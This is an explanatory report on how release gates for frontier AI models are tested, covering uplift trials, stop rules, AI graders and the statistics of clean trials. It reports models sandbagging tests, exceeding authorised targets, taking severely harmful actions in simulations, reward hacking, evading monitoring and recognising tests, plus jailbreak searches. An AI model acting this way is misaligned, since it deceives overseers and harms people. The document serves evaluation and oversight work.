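Laboratory trials are uplift studies in which novices try to carry out safe versions of the steps towards a biological weapon. They give the most direct evidence of how much a model helps novices in practice, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* says they are extremely resource intensive and may not make sense for every model. It suggests running them periodically and applying the results to similar models. OpenAI did roughly this for Astra, relying on earlier laboratory studies as well as its question sets, and said further studies might change its conclusion.

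Evaluators can apply an old trial's result to a new model only if both models have taken the same tests. Suppose a trial in March finds that a model gives novices almost no help, and the same model scores 40% on a set of laboratory problems. If a new model scores 35% on those problems in September, the trial supports clearing it too, but not if it scores 60%. A trial that found substantial help is evidence against clearing any later model that scores at least as high as the one in the trial.

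The comparison is weaker if the new model can do something the old one couldn't, such as watch a live video of the experiment. Trials also remove some real obstacles, since the organisers supply the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal. A trial that finds no benefit from the model may have had too few volunteers to detect one.

### When to stop and when to go on

Each stage needs a written rule for deciding whether the model meets the clause, fails it, or goes on to the next stage. The table applies this to clauses 1 to 3 of the sample bar, which cover the ten-step network attack, help for novices, and known attacks against the safeguards.

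| Test | Clause met, stop | Go on | Clause failed, stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, clause 1 | No run gets past step two, and doubling the tokens adds no steps | Anything in between | Any run gets past step six |
| Targeted tests, clause 1 | No run gets past step four with the best tools, and more tokens add no steps | Anything in between | Any run gets past step six |
| Expert work, clause 1 | Specialists fix every fault they find, and still no run gets past step six | No later stage, so the clause stays unproven | Any run gets past step six |
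| Earlier laboratory trial, clause 2 | The trial found little help, and the new model scores no higher on the shared tests | Anything in between, which calls for a new test with novices | The trial found substantial help, and the new model scores at least as high |
| Screen, clause 3 | No attack works on more than 25% of requests | The best attack works on 25% to 50% | An attack works on more than 50% |
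| Expert work, clause 3 | People reread the answers and vary the best attacks, and none works on more than 50% | No later stage, so the clause stays unproven | An attack works on more than 50% |

The gate holds any model that fails clause 3, and any downloadable model that fails clause 1 or 2. If a hosted model fails clause 1 or 2, testers stop that part of the capability testing and test the model's safeguards instead.

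A model should also go on to the next stage if its score is strangely low. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a low score may come from a fault in the test or from a model that is deliberately underperforming. Newer models normally do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of the institute's tasks, depending on the set, so the rule should apply to a fall in the overall score for a domain rather than on a single task.

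Testers have to set these rules before they see results because reasonable choices can reverse an outcome. On OpenAI's 60 questions about unwritten know-how, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if refusals counted as correct, and the threshold was 80%. OpenAI already had an established practice of counting refusals as correct. A team without one could have seen both scores and made a reasonable case for whichever it preferred.

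The Frontier Model Forum notes that a test plan fixed in advance may lock in a mistake, because researchers often discover a test's flaws only while running it. OpenAI, for example, found that the public grader for one cyber benchmark couldn't reliably trace an exploit to its cause. It also corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them because of a misconfiguration. But a gate can allow repairs without letting people move the pass mark. The testers record the fault and the date, repair the test, and rerun it on both the new model and the reference model. A change made after anyone has seen the results can extend the testing, but it can't clear the model unless somebody outside the team agrees that the original test was broken.

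### What AI systems do in the testing

AI systems now write many of the test cases. For one of its safeguard tests, OpenAI had attacker models write jailbreak prompts, with half of the prompts coming from an attacker it had not used in training Astra. That makes it harder for the model to pass by having learned one attacker's patterns. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) used software to reword harmful requests from public benchmarks and place them in simulated workplaces. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample kept the original harm. The other 17% would have tested something else, so people need to check a sample before the model arrives.

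AI systems also run whole audits. In Petri, an auditing tool from 2025, a researcher describes how they suspect a model might misbehave. An auditor model then invents a scenario, simulates the tools, and talks to the model under test over many turns. *ANCHOR* (2026) notes that researchers used similar agents to look for deception and hidden goals in Claude Opus 4 before its release. It also warns that existing auditors often refuse to play a malicious user or fail to draw out harmful work, which makes the model under test look safer than it is.

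Evaluators can use AI to check the tests for flaws. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compared an automated system's findings with 24 flaws that experts had identified in a biology benchmark. The system found 17 to 20 of them exactly, depending on which AI judged the match, and at least 23 when partial matches are included. Evaluators should run this check during preparation, while they still have time to fix the flaws.

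Grading shows the gain in speed most clearly. A jailbreak search on FAR.AI's scale produces 60,000 answers in its first round. At one minute each, a person would need 1,000 hours to grade them, or 125 eight-hour days. An AI grader can work through the answers as they arrive, and a person can check the grader by labeling 600 of them in ten hours. But volunteers still need time to work, and AI doesn't shorten an attack that takes 29 hours to run.

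### Errors by AI graders

AI graders agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the grader agreed with human labels 86.7% of the time, and pairs of people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Emmerson and colleagues found the same pattern. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched manual safety judgements in 269 of 300 conversations.

A grader that usually agrees with people can still make the most serious error, which is missing harmful answers. If only 10% of answers are harmful, a grader that marked every answer safe would agree with people 90% of the time. The people running the gate therefore need to know how many harmful answers the grader misses. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, found that several graders missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. The worst grader's ratio of misses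 to false alarms was about 20 to 1, which fell to about 5 to 1 when its instructions included worked examples.

Grader refusals also make the model under test look safer if testers drop the unscored answers from the total. One grader's safety filter in *UDHRBench* blocked a disproportionate share of the bad answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to score 12 of the answers that Emmerson and colleagues sampled. Testers should count each unscored answer as harmful until a person has read it.

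*Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that evaluators should use a grader's measured miss rate to correct the reported score, and not merely print it alongside. The correction is simple:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

If graders with the same error rates as FAR.AI's (23.6% missed, 2.3% false alarms) report that an attack works on 40% of requests, the corrected figure is (0.40 − 0.023) / (1 − 0.236 − 0.023), or about 51%. The model therefore appears to meet clause 3 but probably violates it. Error rates vary between attacks, so the formula is only a guide, and the screen therefore sends any result above 25% to human readers.

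### Ten working days

The major hosted model from the three-release example is in the full tier. In this invented timetable, two testers work on each of three tracks for ten days, and four specialists join them from day 5 through day 8. This takes 76 person-days and costs about $106,000, excluding computing and payments to volunteers.

| Day | Biology | Cyber | Autonomous behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
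| 1 | Check access to every version. Run question sets overnight on the new model and the reference model | Check access. Run short hacking tasks and the ten-step attack overnight | Check the live monitoring and the off switch. Run short tasks that contain forbidden shortcuts |
| 2 | The new model outscores the reference model, so testing goes on | The model reaches step seven and fails clause 1. Testers turn to the safeguards | The model takes a forbidden shortcut in 2 of 50 runs, so testing goes on |
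| 3 | Tune prompts on practice problems. Start known attacks on both models | Start known attacks on both models | Start tasks that last up to 48 hours, with staff watching in shifts |
| 4 | Finish tuning. Retest the attacks that worked on new requests | Retest the attacks that worked on new requests | Continue the long tasks |
| 5 | Forty novices start on laboratory problems with the unprotected model | Run the remaining attacks on every request. Specialists add their own | Start a second set of long tasks with better tools |
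| 6 | The novices finish 14 points ahead of the control group, so the model fails clause 2 | Check that the protected model still answers harmless questions | Scan the finished transcripts |
| 7 | Specialists reread answers to the strongest attack | Specialists vary the strongest attacks | Specialists read flagged transcripts and a random sample |
| 8 | Specialists vary the attack. Testers check harmless questions and finish the analysis | Finish the analysis | Finish the analysis |
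| 9 | Complete the draft report and list what nobody tested | Same | Same |
| 10 | The developer checks for factual errors. Findings are due | Same | Same |

Ten days are enough only because the tracks run in parallel and the slowest work was done before the model arrived. The control group had already finished its problems, and a laboratory trial had shown that performance on these problems predicts practical skill.

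By day 6 the model has failed both capability clauses, so its release depends on the safeguards. The AI grader scores the strongest biology attack as working on 31% of requests, which falls in the middle band. After rereading the answers, the specialists put the rate at 39%, and their best variation of the attack reaches 44%. The model narrowly meets clause 3 in biology. In cyber, no attack works on more than 12% of requests.

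The autonomy track has no pass mark because the sample bar has no clause for it. Its findings still belong in the report, since the person who gives the verdict may want to attach conditions, such as a limit on how long the model can work unattended.

### The same model in three days

Now suppose the developer brings the launch forward and the evaluators have only three days. The first day is unchanged. On the second, they read the results of the screen and run known attacks on the safeguards overnight. On the third, they write the report. They still learn that the model reaches step seven, and they can also inspect the planned release and check that the model answers harmless questions. If a known attack works on more than half of the requests, they can still recommend a hold.

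They can no longer make several of the claims in the ten-day report:

- They can't say how much the model helps novices, because no volunteers have used it. They know only that it outscored the reference model on written questions.
- They can't say that the biology safeguards meet clause 3. The strongest attack is at 31% according to the AI grader, and the rule requires people to reread the answers.
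- They can't say that attacks succeed at most 1.1 times as often as against the reference model. One night of attacks, split between two models, is too little to detect so small a difference.
- They can't say anything about tasks that last for days. Astra's first browser attack took 29 hours, so a test with a 24-hour limit would have recorded a failure.
- They can't say that the scores are free of leaked answers and broken tools, because nobody has read the transcripts.

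The AI Security Institute faced a milder version of this problem with Astra. It had limited time to study whether people could monitor the model's reasoning, and completed four tests, none of which involved agents. It reported that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but made no claim about how well monitoring would work overall.

Three days are therefore enough to hold back the major hosted model, but not to clear it for release. They could be enough to clear a much weaker model if it got no further than step two in any run of the network attack and scored lower on biology than a model that had given novices little help in the laboratory.

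## How many trials support a pass

Clause 1 of the sample bar requires that the model never get past step six of the simulated network attack. Testers can't prove this with any number of runs; they can only show that the model gets past step six less often than some stated rate. The more runs they do, the lower that rate can be.

A trial is one attempt, such as one run of the network attack or one jailbreak tried on one request. A trial fails if the model does what the clause forbids. The failure rate, p, is the share of trials that would fail if testers could run an unlimited number.

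### No failures in n trials

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is close to 3/n. Any higher rate would produce this result less than 5% of the time, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that nobody saw in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Under this rule, a release gate needs about 300 clean trials to support "below 1%" (the exact number is 299). The table also gives the computing cost at $10 a run, the average price of a 50-million-token cyber attempt.

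| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean trials needed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | $590 |
| Below 1% | 299 | $2,990 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about $30,000 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | about $300,000 |

By this count, the weak model's forty failed attacks on the network would support only the claim that its success rate is below about 7%. Testers could still clear the model because every attempt ended far short of success.

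Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight widely used sets of safety tests, the largest with 2,100 prompts. After a run with no failures, seven are large enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but none can support a claim of below 0.1%. For harms much rarer than that, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

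The usual method for calculating error bars doesn't work when there are no failures. It estimates uncertainty from the observed failure rate, so it gives 0% ± 0% regardless of the number of trials. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that these error bars are also too narrow in less extreme cases. With 100 simulated questions, the "95%" intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, the paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which take one line of code.

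A rule that allows no failures can reject good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes a real gate of this kind for robot skills, which requires at least 95 successes in 100 trials and no safety aborts. Twelve development campaigns reached 95 successes, but five of them failed because of safety aborts. A skill that aborts 1% of the time would have only a 37% chance of passing this gate. The researchers ran 300 more trials on each of the four campaigns closest to the threshold and concluded that two of the verdicts were correct, one was probably bad luck, and one was too close for such a rule to decide.

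Testers can allow for bad luck by running more trials. One failure in 473 trials also supports "below 1%", as do two in 628. But testers have to choose the number of trials beforehand.

These figures assume that the grader notices every failure. If graders missed as many failures as FAR.AI's did, testers would need about 390 clean trials instead of 299. Graders like FAR.AI's would also almost certainly raise a false alarm in 300 trials of a model that never fails, so testers have to reread the flagged answers or change the pass mark. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate the grader reports. At FAR.AI's error rates, a true rate of 1% corresponds to a reported rate of about 3%.

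### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

A fixed number of trials wastes time on models that are clearly good or clearly bad. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a method that lets testers check the results after every trial and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Manufacturers used it to check the quality of their output.

The people running the gate choose four numbers. In this example, they consider a failure rate of 1% tolerable and a rate of 5% unacceptable. They accept a 5% chance of holding a model whose rate is 1% (a false hold) and a 5% chance of passing a model whose rate is 5% (a false pass).

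After each trial, the testers update the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under the unacceptable rate divided by their probability under the tolerable rate. The ratio starts at 1. A clean trial has a 95% chance under the unacceptable rate and a 99% chance under the tolerable one, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. A failure is five times as likely under the unacceptable rate, so it multiplies the ratio by 5. The testers hold the model if the ratio reaches 19 (0.95/0.05) and pass it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

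If every trial is clean, the ratio reaches 1/19 at trial 72 and the model passes. One failure cancels the effect of about 39 clean trials. Two failures within the first eight trials push the ratio above 19, and the gate holds the model.

| Failures so far | The model passes if it gets to trial | The model is held if the latest failure comes by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | – |
| 1 | 112 | – |
| 2 | 152 | 8 |
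| 3 | 192 | 48 |
| 4 | 232 | 88 |

Under Wald's approximation, a sequential test needs about 107 trials on average for a model that fails exactly 1% of the time, and about 64 for one that fails 5% of the time. A fixed-length test with the same error rates always needs 181 trials, and passes the model if at most four fail.

A pass on this test suggests that the model's failure rate is below 5%, but doesn't establish that it is below 1%. Seventy-two trials without a failure would support only a rate below about 4%, and a model with a true rate of 2.5% passes about half the time. If the bar is a rate below 1%, the test has to set the unacceptable rate at 1% and the tolerable rate lower still, which takes many more trials.

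Models between the two rates also take the longest to test. The test does end eventually, averaging roughly 130 trials even at 2.5%, so *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* overstates the problem when it warns that the procedure may never end in such cases. But a single run can go on well past the deadline, so the plan should set a maximum, say 250 trials, and send any model still undecided to the next stage.

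### Checking without a rule

Wald's limits allow for testers checking the results after every trial. Because ordinary statistical tests don't allow for this, testers who check the results repeatedly reach wrong conclusions more often than they think.

Suppose testers want to show that a model fails less than 5% of the time and plan 59 trials. The model fails one, so they extend the test to 93 trials, where a single failure still supports the claim. They extend it again after each further failure, to 124, 153 and then 181 trials, and the standard tables allow one more failure each time. Any one of these five tests would be sound if the testers had chosen it in advance. Used in sequence, they give the model five chances to pass, and a model with a true failure rate of exactly 5% passes about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

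The same thing happens in medicine. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, Pocock (1978) calculated how often researchers would wrongly declare one of two equally good treatments better if they tested at the 5% level each time they looked at the results. The error rate is 14% with five looks, 19% with ten, and 37% with a hundred. Of the 40 cancer trials Pocock surveyed, 33 included interim looks at the results, and most had no rule for when to stop.

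Pocock's remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. With five looks, a result must be significant at the 1.58% level to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Pocock applied this to a lymphoma trial in which 34% of patients responded to one drug combination and 53% to another. At the fifth and last look, the difference was significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at 1.58%, so Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive.

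Companies that compare versions of a website face the same temptation because their dashboards update all day. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and a colleague, 2015) presents a measure of significance that stays accurate no matter when someone stops the test. *CELEUS* (2026) applies the idea to AI evaluation, using intervals that remain valid even when testers also choose the most informative questions as they go.

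Several recent tools save trials in this way. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to results from 206 models that work with images and text. Testers who accept a margin of ±2.5 points could skip 80% of the trials. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the AI Security Institute, describes a tool that stops asking a question once its score is precise enough. In nine experiments with about 2,000 planned trials each, the tool would have cut 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

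However, a precise score isn't always enough for a gate. Pilditch's experiments stopped when the interval was less than five points wide, and such an interval could run from 0% to almost 5%. For scores below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that testers don't stop before a rare success appears. None of the nine main experiments had a score that low, although Pilditch tested the feature separately. A better rule for a gate, which Arviv and colleagues also describe, is to stop when testers are confident that the score is above or below the pass mark. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that the savings depend on how hard the decision is. A model near the pass mark will need most of its trials whatever the method.

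### Thirty scenarios are not 300

Testers can reach 300 trials quickly by writing 30 scenarios and running each one ten times. But if a model resists an attack once, it will probably resist again when the testers rerun the same scenario. They therefore learn less from ten runs of one scenario than from one run of each of ten scenarios.

The correlation between runs of the same scenario, written ρ (rho), measures how much less. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always give the same result. With m runs per scenario:

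effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation is 0.5, the 300 trials are worth 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55. A clean record then supports "below about 5%", not "below 1%". The formula is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a fuller statistical model for the final report. It is accurate enough to show how the testers should have spent their 300 trials:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Effective trials if ρ is 0.5 |
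|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 55 |
| 60 | 5 | 100 |
| 150 | 2 | 200 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 |

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on real results. A model's score on 100 mathematics problems typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between samples when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score 51% of the time. The correlation between results on problems from the same template was about 0.74. For programming tasks from the same software project it was about 0.04, but even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

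Testers have to estimate the correlation from data, which they can do before the new model arrives. Qiu used results from ten earlier systems to predict the loss of precision for a typical new programming system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. A gate team can do the same with the baselines it runs on the previous model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST, 2026) recommends statistical models that separate the sources of variation and estimate how hard each question is.

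*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) already recommended error bars that account for related questions. But Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. A test would have to be roughly three to six times as large to justify standard errors that small.

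Developers' reports often omit the information readers need to correct this. In its report on Claude 2, which Kaur examines, Anthropic says that 4 of 328 prompts drew a harmful response. The company sampled five responses to each prompt but reported only the number of prompts, so nobody outside can work out how often a single response was harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

### Ten tests of one sound model

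A gate usually tests several domains, and a model has to pass in all of them. If a sound model takes ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false hold, the chance that at least one stops it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With false holds that frequent, developers would soon dismiss holds as noise.

The remedy is to divide the allowance among the tests. If each test has a 0.5% chance of a false hold, the total chance is about 5%. In Wald's test, a good model then needs only one more clean trial to pass, 73 instead of 72. Bad models take longer to catch, because two or three early failures are no longer enough for a hold. The average number of trials for a model that fails 5% of the time rises from about 64 to about 117.

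False passes don't add up in the same way. A model that is dangerous in biology still has to pass the biology test, and adding nine other tests doesn't make that easier. The gate can therefore leave each test's false-pass rate unchanged as tests are added.

### A low rate and a patient user

A model with a failure rate of 0.5% per attempt would meet a bar of 1%, but a user who tries 100 times would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of causing at least one failure, if the attempts are independent. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%, and testers would need about 5,800 trials without a failure to show it.

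The number of users matters too. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of requests. At 0.5%, a million requests of the kind tested would produce 5,000 failures. A gate should therefore set a limit for the whole period of use that matters, such as "at most a 5% chance of any failure in 100 attempts", and derive the rate per trial from that. The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In the paper's experiments, one model gave incoherent answers 6.1% of the time, while another almost never did but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time.

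### Random trials and a determined attacker

Random trials measure how often a typical attempt succeeds. An attacker looks for the one attempt that works and then repeats it.

FAR.AI's random search tried 1,000 of more than 100 million combinations and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, this supports the claim that fewer than 0.3% of the combinations work. About 300,000 could still work, and an attacker needs only one, which they can then publish.

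Expert red-teaming supplies few trials. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert, each based on the last answer, as a single trial. The prompts aren't independent, so a report that counted them as a hundred trials would greatly exaggerate its evidence. To get a second trial, another expert has to start again without seeing the first one's work.

One good red-team campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of random prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a red team has a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe model and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptable one. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Random prompts would need about 4,400 trials without a harmful answer to lower the odds as much, if an unsafe model gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.05%. When a red team breaks almost every model it attacks,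 its failure is much weaker evidence about whether a model is unsafe.

Testers need to know how good their red team is before they can use this calculation. Kaur suggests testing the red team on a model known to have the weakness, which few developers report doing. A gate team could try its red-teamers on Grok 4.5, in which FAR.AI's expert found 385 universal jailbreaks. If they find none, their failure to break a new model is very weak evidence that it is secure.

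### Comparing two models or two groups

Clause 4 of the sample bar allows attacks to succeed at most 1.1 times as often as they do against the reference model. Testing this clause takes far more trials than testing the others. If 20% of attacks succeed against the reference model, the limit is 22%, and testers would need about 5,500 independent attacks on each model to have an 80% chance of confirming that an equally safe model meets it.

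They can save most of this work by running the same attacks on both models and comparing the results attack by attack. An attack that works on one model often works on the other, so much of the noise cancels out. If the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.8, about 1,100 attacks are enough.

Increasing the number of volunteers is harder. Clause 2 allows novices with the model to solve at most ten percentage points more of the problems than the control group. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has 40 people, random error means the measured difference would have to be less than three points to support a pass with 95% confidence. Testers would need about 200 people in each group to give a model whose true effect is five points an 80% chance of passing.

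### A thousand releases through two stages

The people running the gate can't judge how well its stages work together from the chance of error in a single test. Suppose 1,000 releases pass through a screen and a second stage, and 50 are below the bar. The screen catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. The second stage is 95% accurate for both groups.

| | Below the bar | Meet the bar |
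|---|---|---|
| Releases | 50 | 950 |
| Cleared by the screen | 5 | 760 |
| Escalated to the second stage | 45 | 190 |
| Held after the second stage | about 43 | about 10 |

The screen escalates 235 releases, and four out of five of them are fine. A false alarm usually leads only to another test, but a bad model that passes the screen is never checked again. Of the seven or so bad models that get through, the screen missed five. A perfect second stage would catch only 45 of the 50 bad models, whereas a screen that caught 98% would raise the total to about 47 with the second stage unchanged.

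The screen must therefore be tuned to miss very few bad models, even if it flags many good ones. But a screen that escalated everything would save no time. If the team lowers the screen's cut-off to catch 98% of bad models, it might wrongly flag 40% of the good ones. Escalations would then rise from 235 to 429, lengthening the queue for the second stage.

### Weighing a false pass against a false hold

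Whether those extra escalations are worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. At $29,000 for targeted tests in one domain, 194 more escalations cost about $5.6 million. They catch roughly four more bad models but wrongly hold nine or ten more good ones. If each false hold costs $10 million in lost sales and delay, the stricter screen saves money when a false pass costs more than about $27 million, or 2.7 times as much as a false hold. A false pass surely costs far more than that if the model could help someone build a weapon.

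The same comparison sets the cut-off for a single model. If a false pass is L times as bad as a false hold, releasing the model makes sense only when the chance that it is below the bar is less than 1/(1 + L). When L is 100, that chance has to be below about 1%.

The number of trials needed also depends on what people believed before the test. Kaur gives the rule that the likelihood ratio has to fall to 1 / (L × prior odds), where the prior odds are the chance that the model is below the bar divided by the chance that it isn't. The next table applies this rule to the earlier choice between failure rates of 1% and 5%.

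| A false pass costs this many times a false hold | Clean trials if 5% of such models are below the bar | Clean trials if half are |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 56 |
| 100 | 41 | 112 |
| 1,000 | 97 | 168 |
| 10,000 | 152 | 224 |

When a gate has to separate a failure rate of 1% from one of 5%, raising the stakes tenfold adds only about 56 clean trials, so caution is practical. Distinguishing closer or lower failure rates takes many more trials. With even odds and a ratio of 100, Kaur needs 915 clean trials to tell 1% from 0.5%, and 9,204 to tell 0.1% from 0.05%.

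Trials also take money and time. QuantEcon's *Bayesian versus Frequentist Decision Rules* assigns a loss to each kind of error and a price to every further observation. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* explains that the best rule for such a problem is Wald's test, with limits that depend on those losses and that price. The earlier example used equal 5% error rates only for simplicity. If the gate allows a false pass 0.5% of the time and keeps false holds at 5%, a model needs 128 clean trials to pass instead of 72.

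The zero in the table shows how easily someone could misuse this method. If only 5% of models are below the bar and a false pass is just ten times as bad as a false hold, the model would be released without any test. A hold mostly harms the developer, while much of the harm from a false pass falls on other people, so the developer will tend to choose a low ratio. It will also tend to believe that its own models are sound. The gate's rules should therefore fix the ratio and the prior odds before testing, and should base the prior odds on the record of similar releases. When there is no such record, as with the first model of a new kind, even odds are a safer starting point than the developer's estimate.

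## When a passing result misleads

More trials make it less likely that a model passes by luck, but they don't fix a flawed test. If testers give a model a broken tool, even 3,000 runs without a success won't show how often it would succeed with a working one. A model that should fail can also pass because the developer releases a different version from the one tested, because the model learned the test in training, or because the test cannot tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Some models also recognise tests and behave differently in them.

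### Testers who stop too early

An elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what a more skilled or better-funded user could get it to do. Too little computing time is a common cause. When the AI Security Institute raised its token limit twentyfold, the best models went from two-hour cyber tasks to fourteen-hour ones.

Wording can matter as much. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also built RealityTest, which checks whether models admit to being AI when asked. In reply to direct questions, 17 text models admitted it at rates ranging from 8% to 92%. The question's phrasing explained 26 to 37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained 10 to 18%. Although RealityTest doesn't measure a dangerous capability, a tester who writes every capability prompt in one style runs the same risk of measuring the style more than the model.

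A score that is still rising when testing stops is the clearest sign of a gap. Suppose a model reaches step three of the simulated network attack with 10 million tokens, step four with 20 million and step five with 40 million, where the testers stop. The model meets clause 1 of the sample bar because it has not got past step six. But each doubling of tokens added a step, so if the trend continued, the model would reach step seven with 160 million tokens. At the average price of $10 for 50 million tokens, that run would cost an attacker about $32.

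The trend might flatten before then, and testers can find out in a day. They repeat the most successful runs with twice the tokens, with the tools that worked best on the previous model, and with prompts from a colleague who hasn't seen the first set. They should choose the best prompt on practice tasks and then measure it on fresh ones, because the highest score among ten prompts is partly luck. If none of these changes affects the score, the gap is probably small. Nobody can show that a better prompt doesn't exist, so the report should list the tokens, tools and working days behind each result.

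### A different version at launch

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) covered an early checkpoint, which completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI tested a newer checkpoint about a month later. Shah (2026) quotes the result in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the same network and 3 of 10 on a second one, called Cooling Tower. Two equally able versions would differ by at least three successes about 26% of the time, so the higher score on the first network could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of a real gain, because no model had completed that network before.

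Changes in behaviour can be harder to detect than changes in ability. Anthropic trained a second version of Claude Mythos 5 without some of the tasks that reward a model for accepting that a job can't be done. Its tests showed only a small decline, within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse. Evaluators who had tested only the first version would have described a model that no customer used, and quickly rerunning the same tests on the second might not have revealed the difference.

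The software around the model can also differ between tests and customer use. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, gives the model slightly different instructions when it runs automatically than when a person is typing, and leaves out the user's email address. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, who ran the tool automatically in a study for the non-profit laboratory Transluce, had to reconstruct the normal instructions before they could test what customers get.

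The quickest way to check that the launched model is the one tested is a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes. The developer computes one for the weights, the standing instructions and the filter settings when testing begins, and again on launch day. Matching codes mean the files are the same, provided someone outside the company watches both calculations. If the developer has compressed the model to make it cheaper to run, the codes will differ even though the model may behave almost identically. The evaluators then need to rerun a small set of tests on the compressed version, starting with those where the original scored closest to a pass mark.

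### Tests the model has already learned

Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, which usually leads to a false hold. But they can cause a false pass when the gate compares a new model with a reference model. Suppose the reference model saw the questions in training and scores 60%, although it would score 40% on unseen questions. The new model never saw the questions and scores 55%. It looks weaker than the reference model but is 15 points stronger.

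GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned about leaks, so it supplemented the benchmark with another version built from software flaws of the previous three months, June to August 2026.

A test that a model has learned is a greater danger when it measures behaviour, because the model can learn the right response to one situation without learning the general rule. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0%. How far this improvement extends to other situations depends partly on how closely the test resembles Astra's training. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which tests it had built after training and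 to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Evaluators can write new variations of the test in a day or two, keeping the difficulty the same but changing the names, setting and wording. If old attacks succeed on 2 of 100 requests and new variations succeed on 20 of 100, the difference is very unlikely to be luck. The gate should use the result from the new variations.

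### Tests that cannot separate models

When the new model and the reference model both score 100%, a relative bar shows no increase in danger, however large the increase is. A harder test can reveal it. On ExploitGym, where models also have to turn known flaws into working attacks, Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%.

A test on which every model scores zero can also mislead, because it may be unable to catch a bad model. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and ran eight of its production models through it. None attacked, including Mythos 5, which took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs in another simulation. To check whether the test could catch a bad model, Anthropic also ran a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to earn rewards by cheating. That model attacked in 38% of runs.

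Evaluators can check a behaviour test the same way they check their red team, by first trying it on a model known to have the weakness the test is meant to detect. If that model passes, they fix or replace the test.

Even a working test covers only one kind of situation. Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to break out of its test environment in Anthropic's simulated coding tasks, but it took severely harmful actions in 33% of runs in the hacking simulation. A gate that used only the coding tasks would have missed those actions.

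### Models that recognise a test

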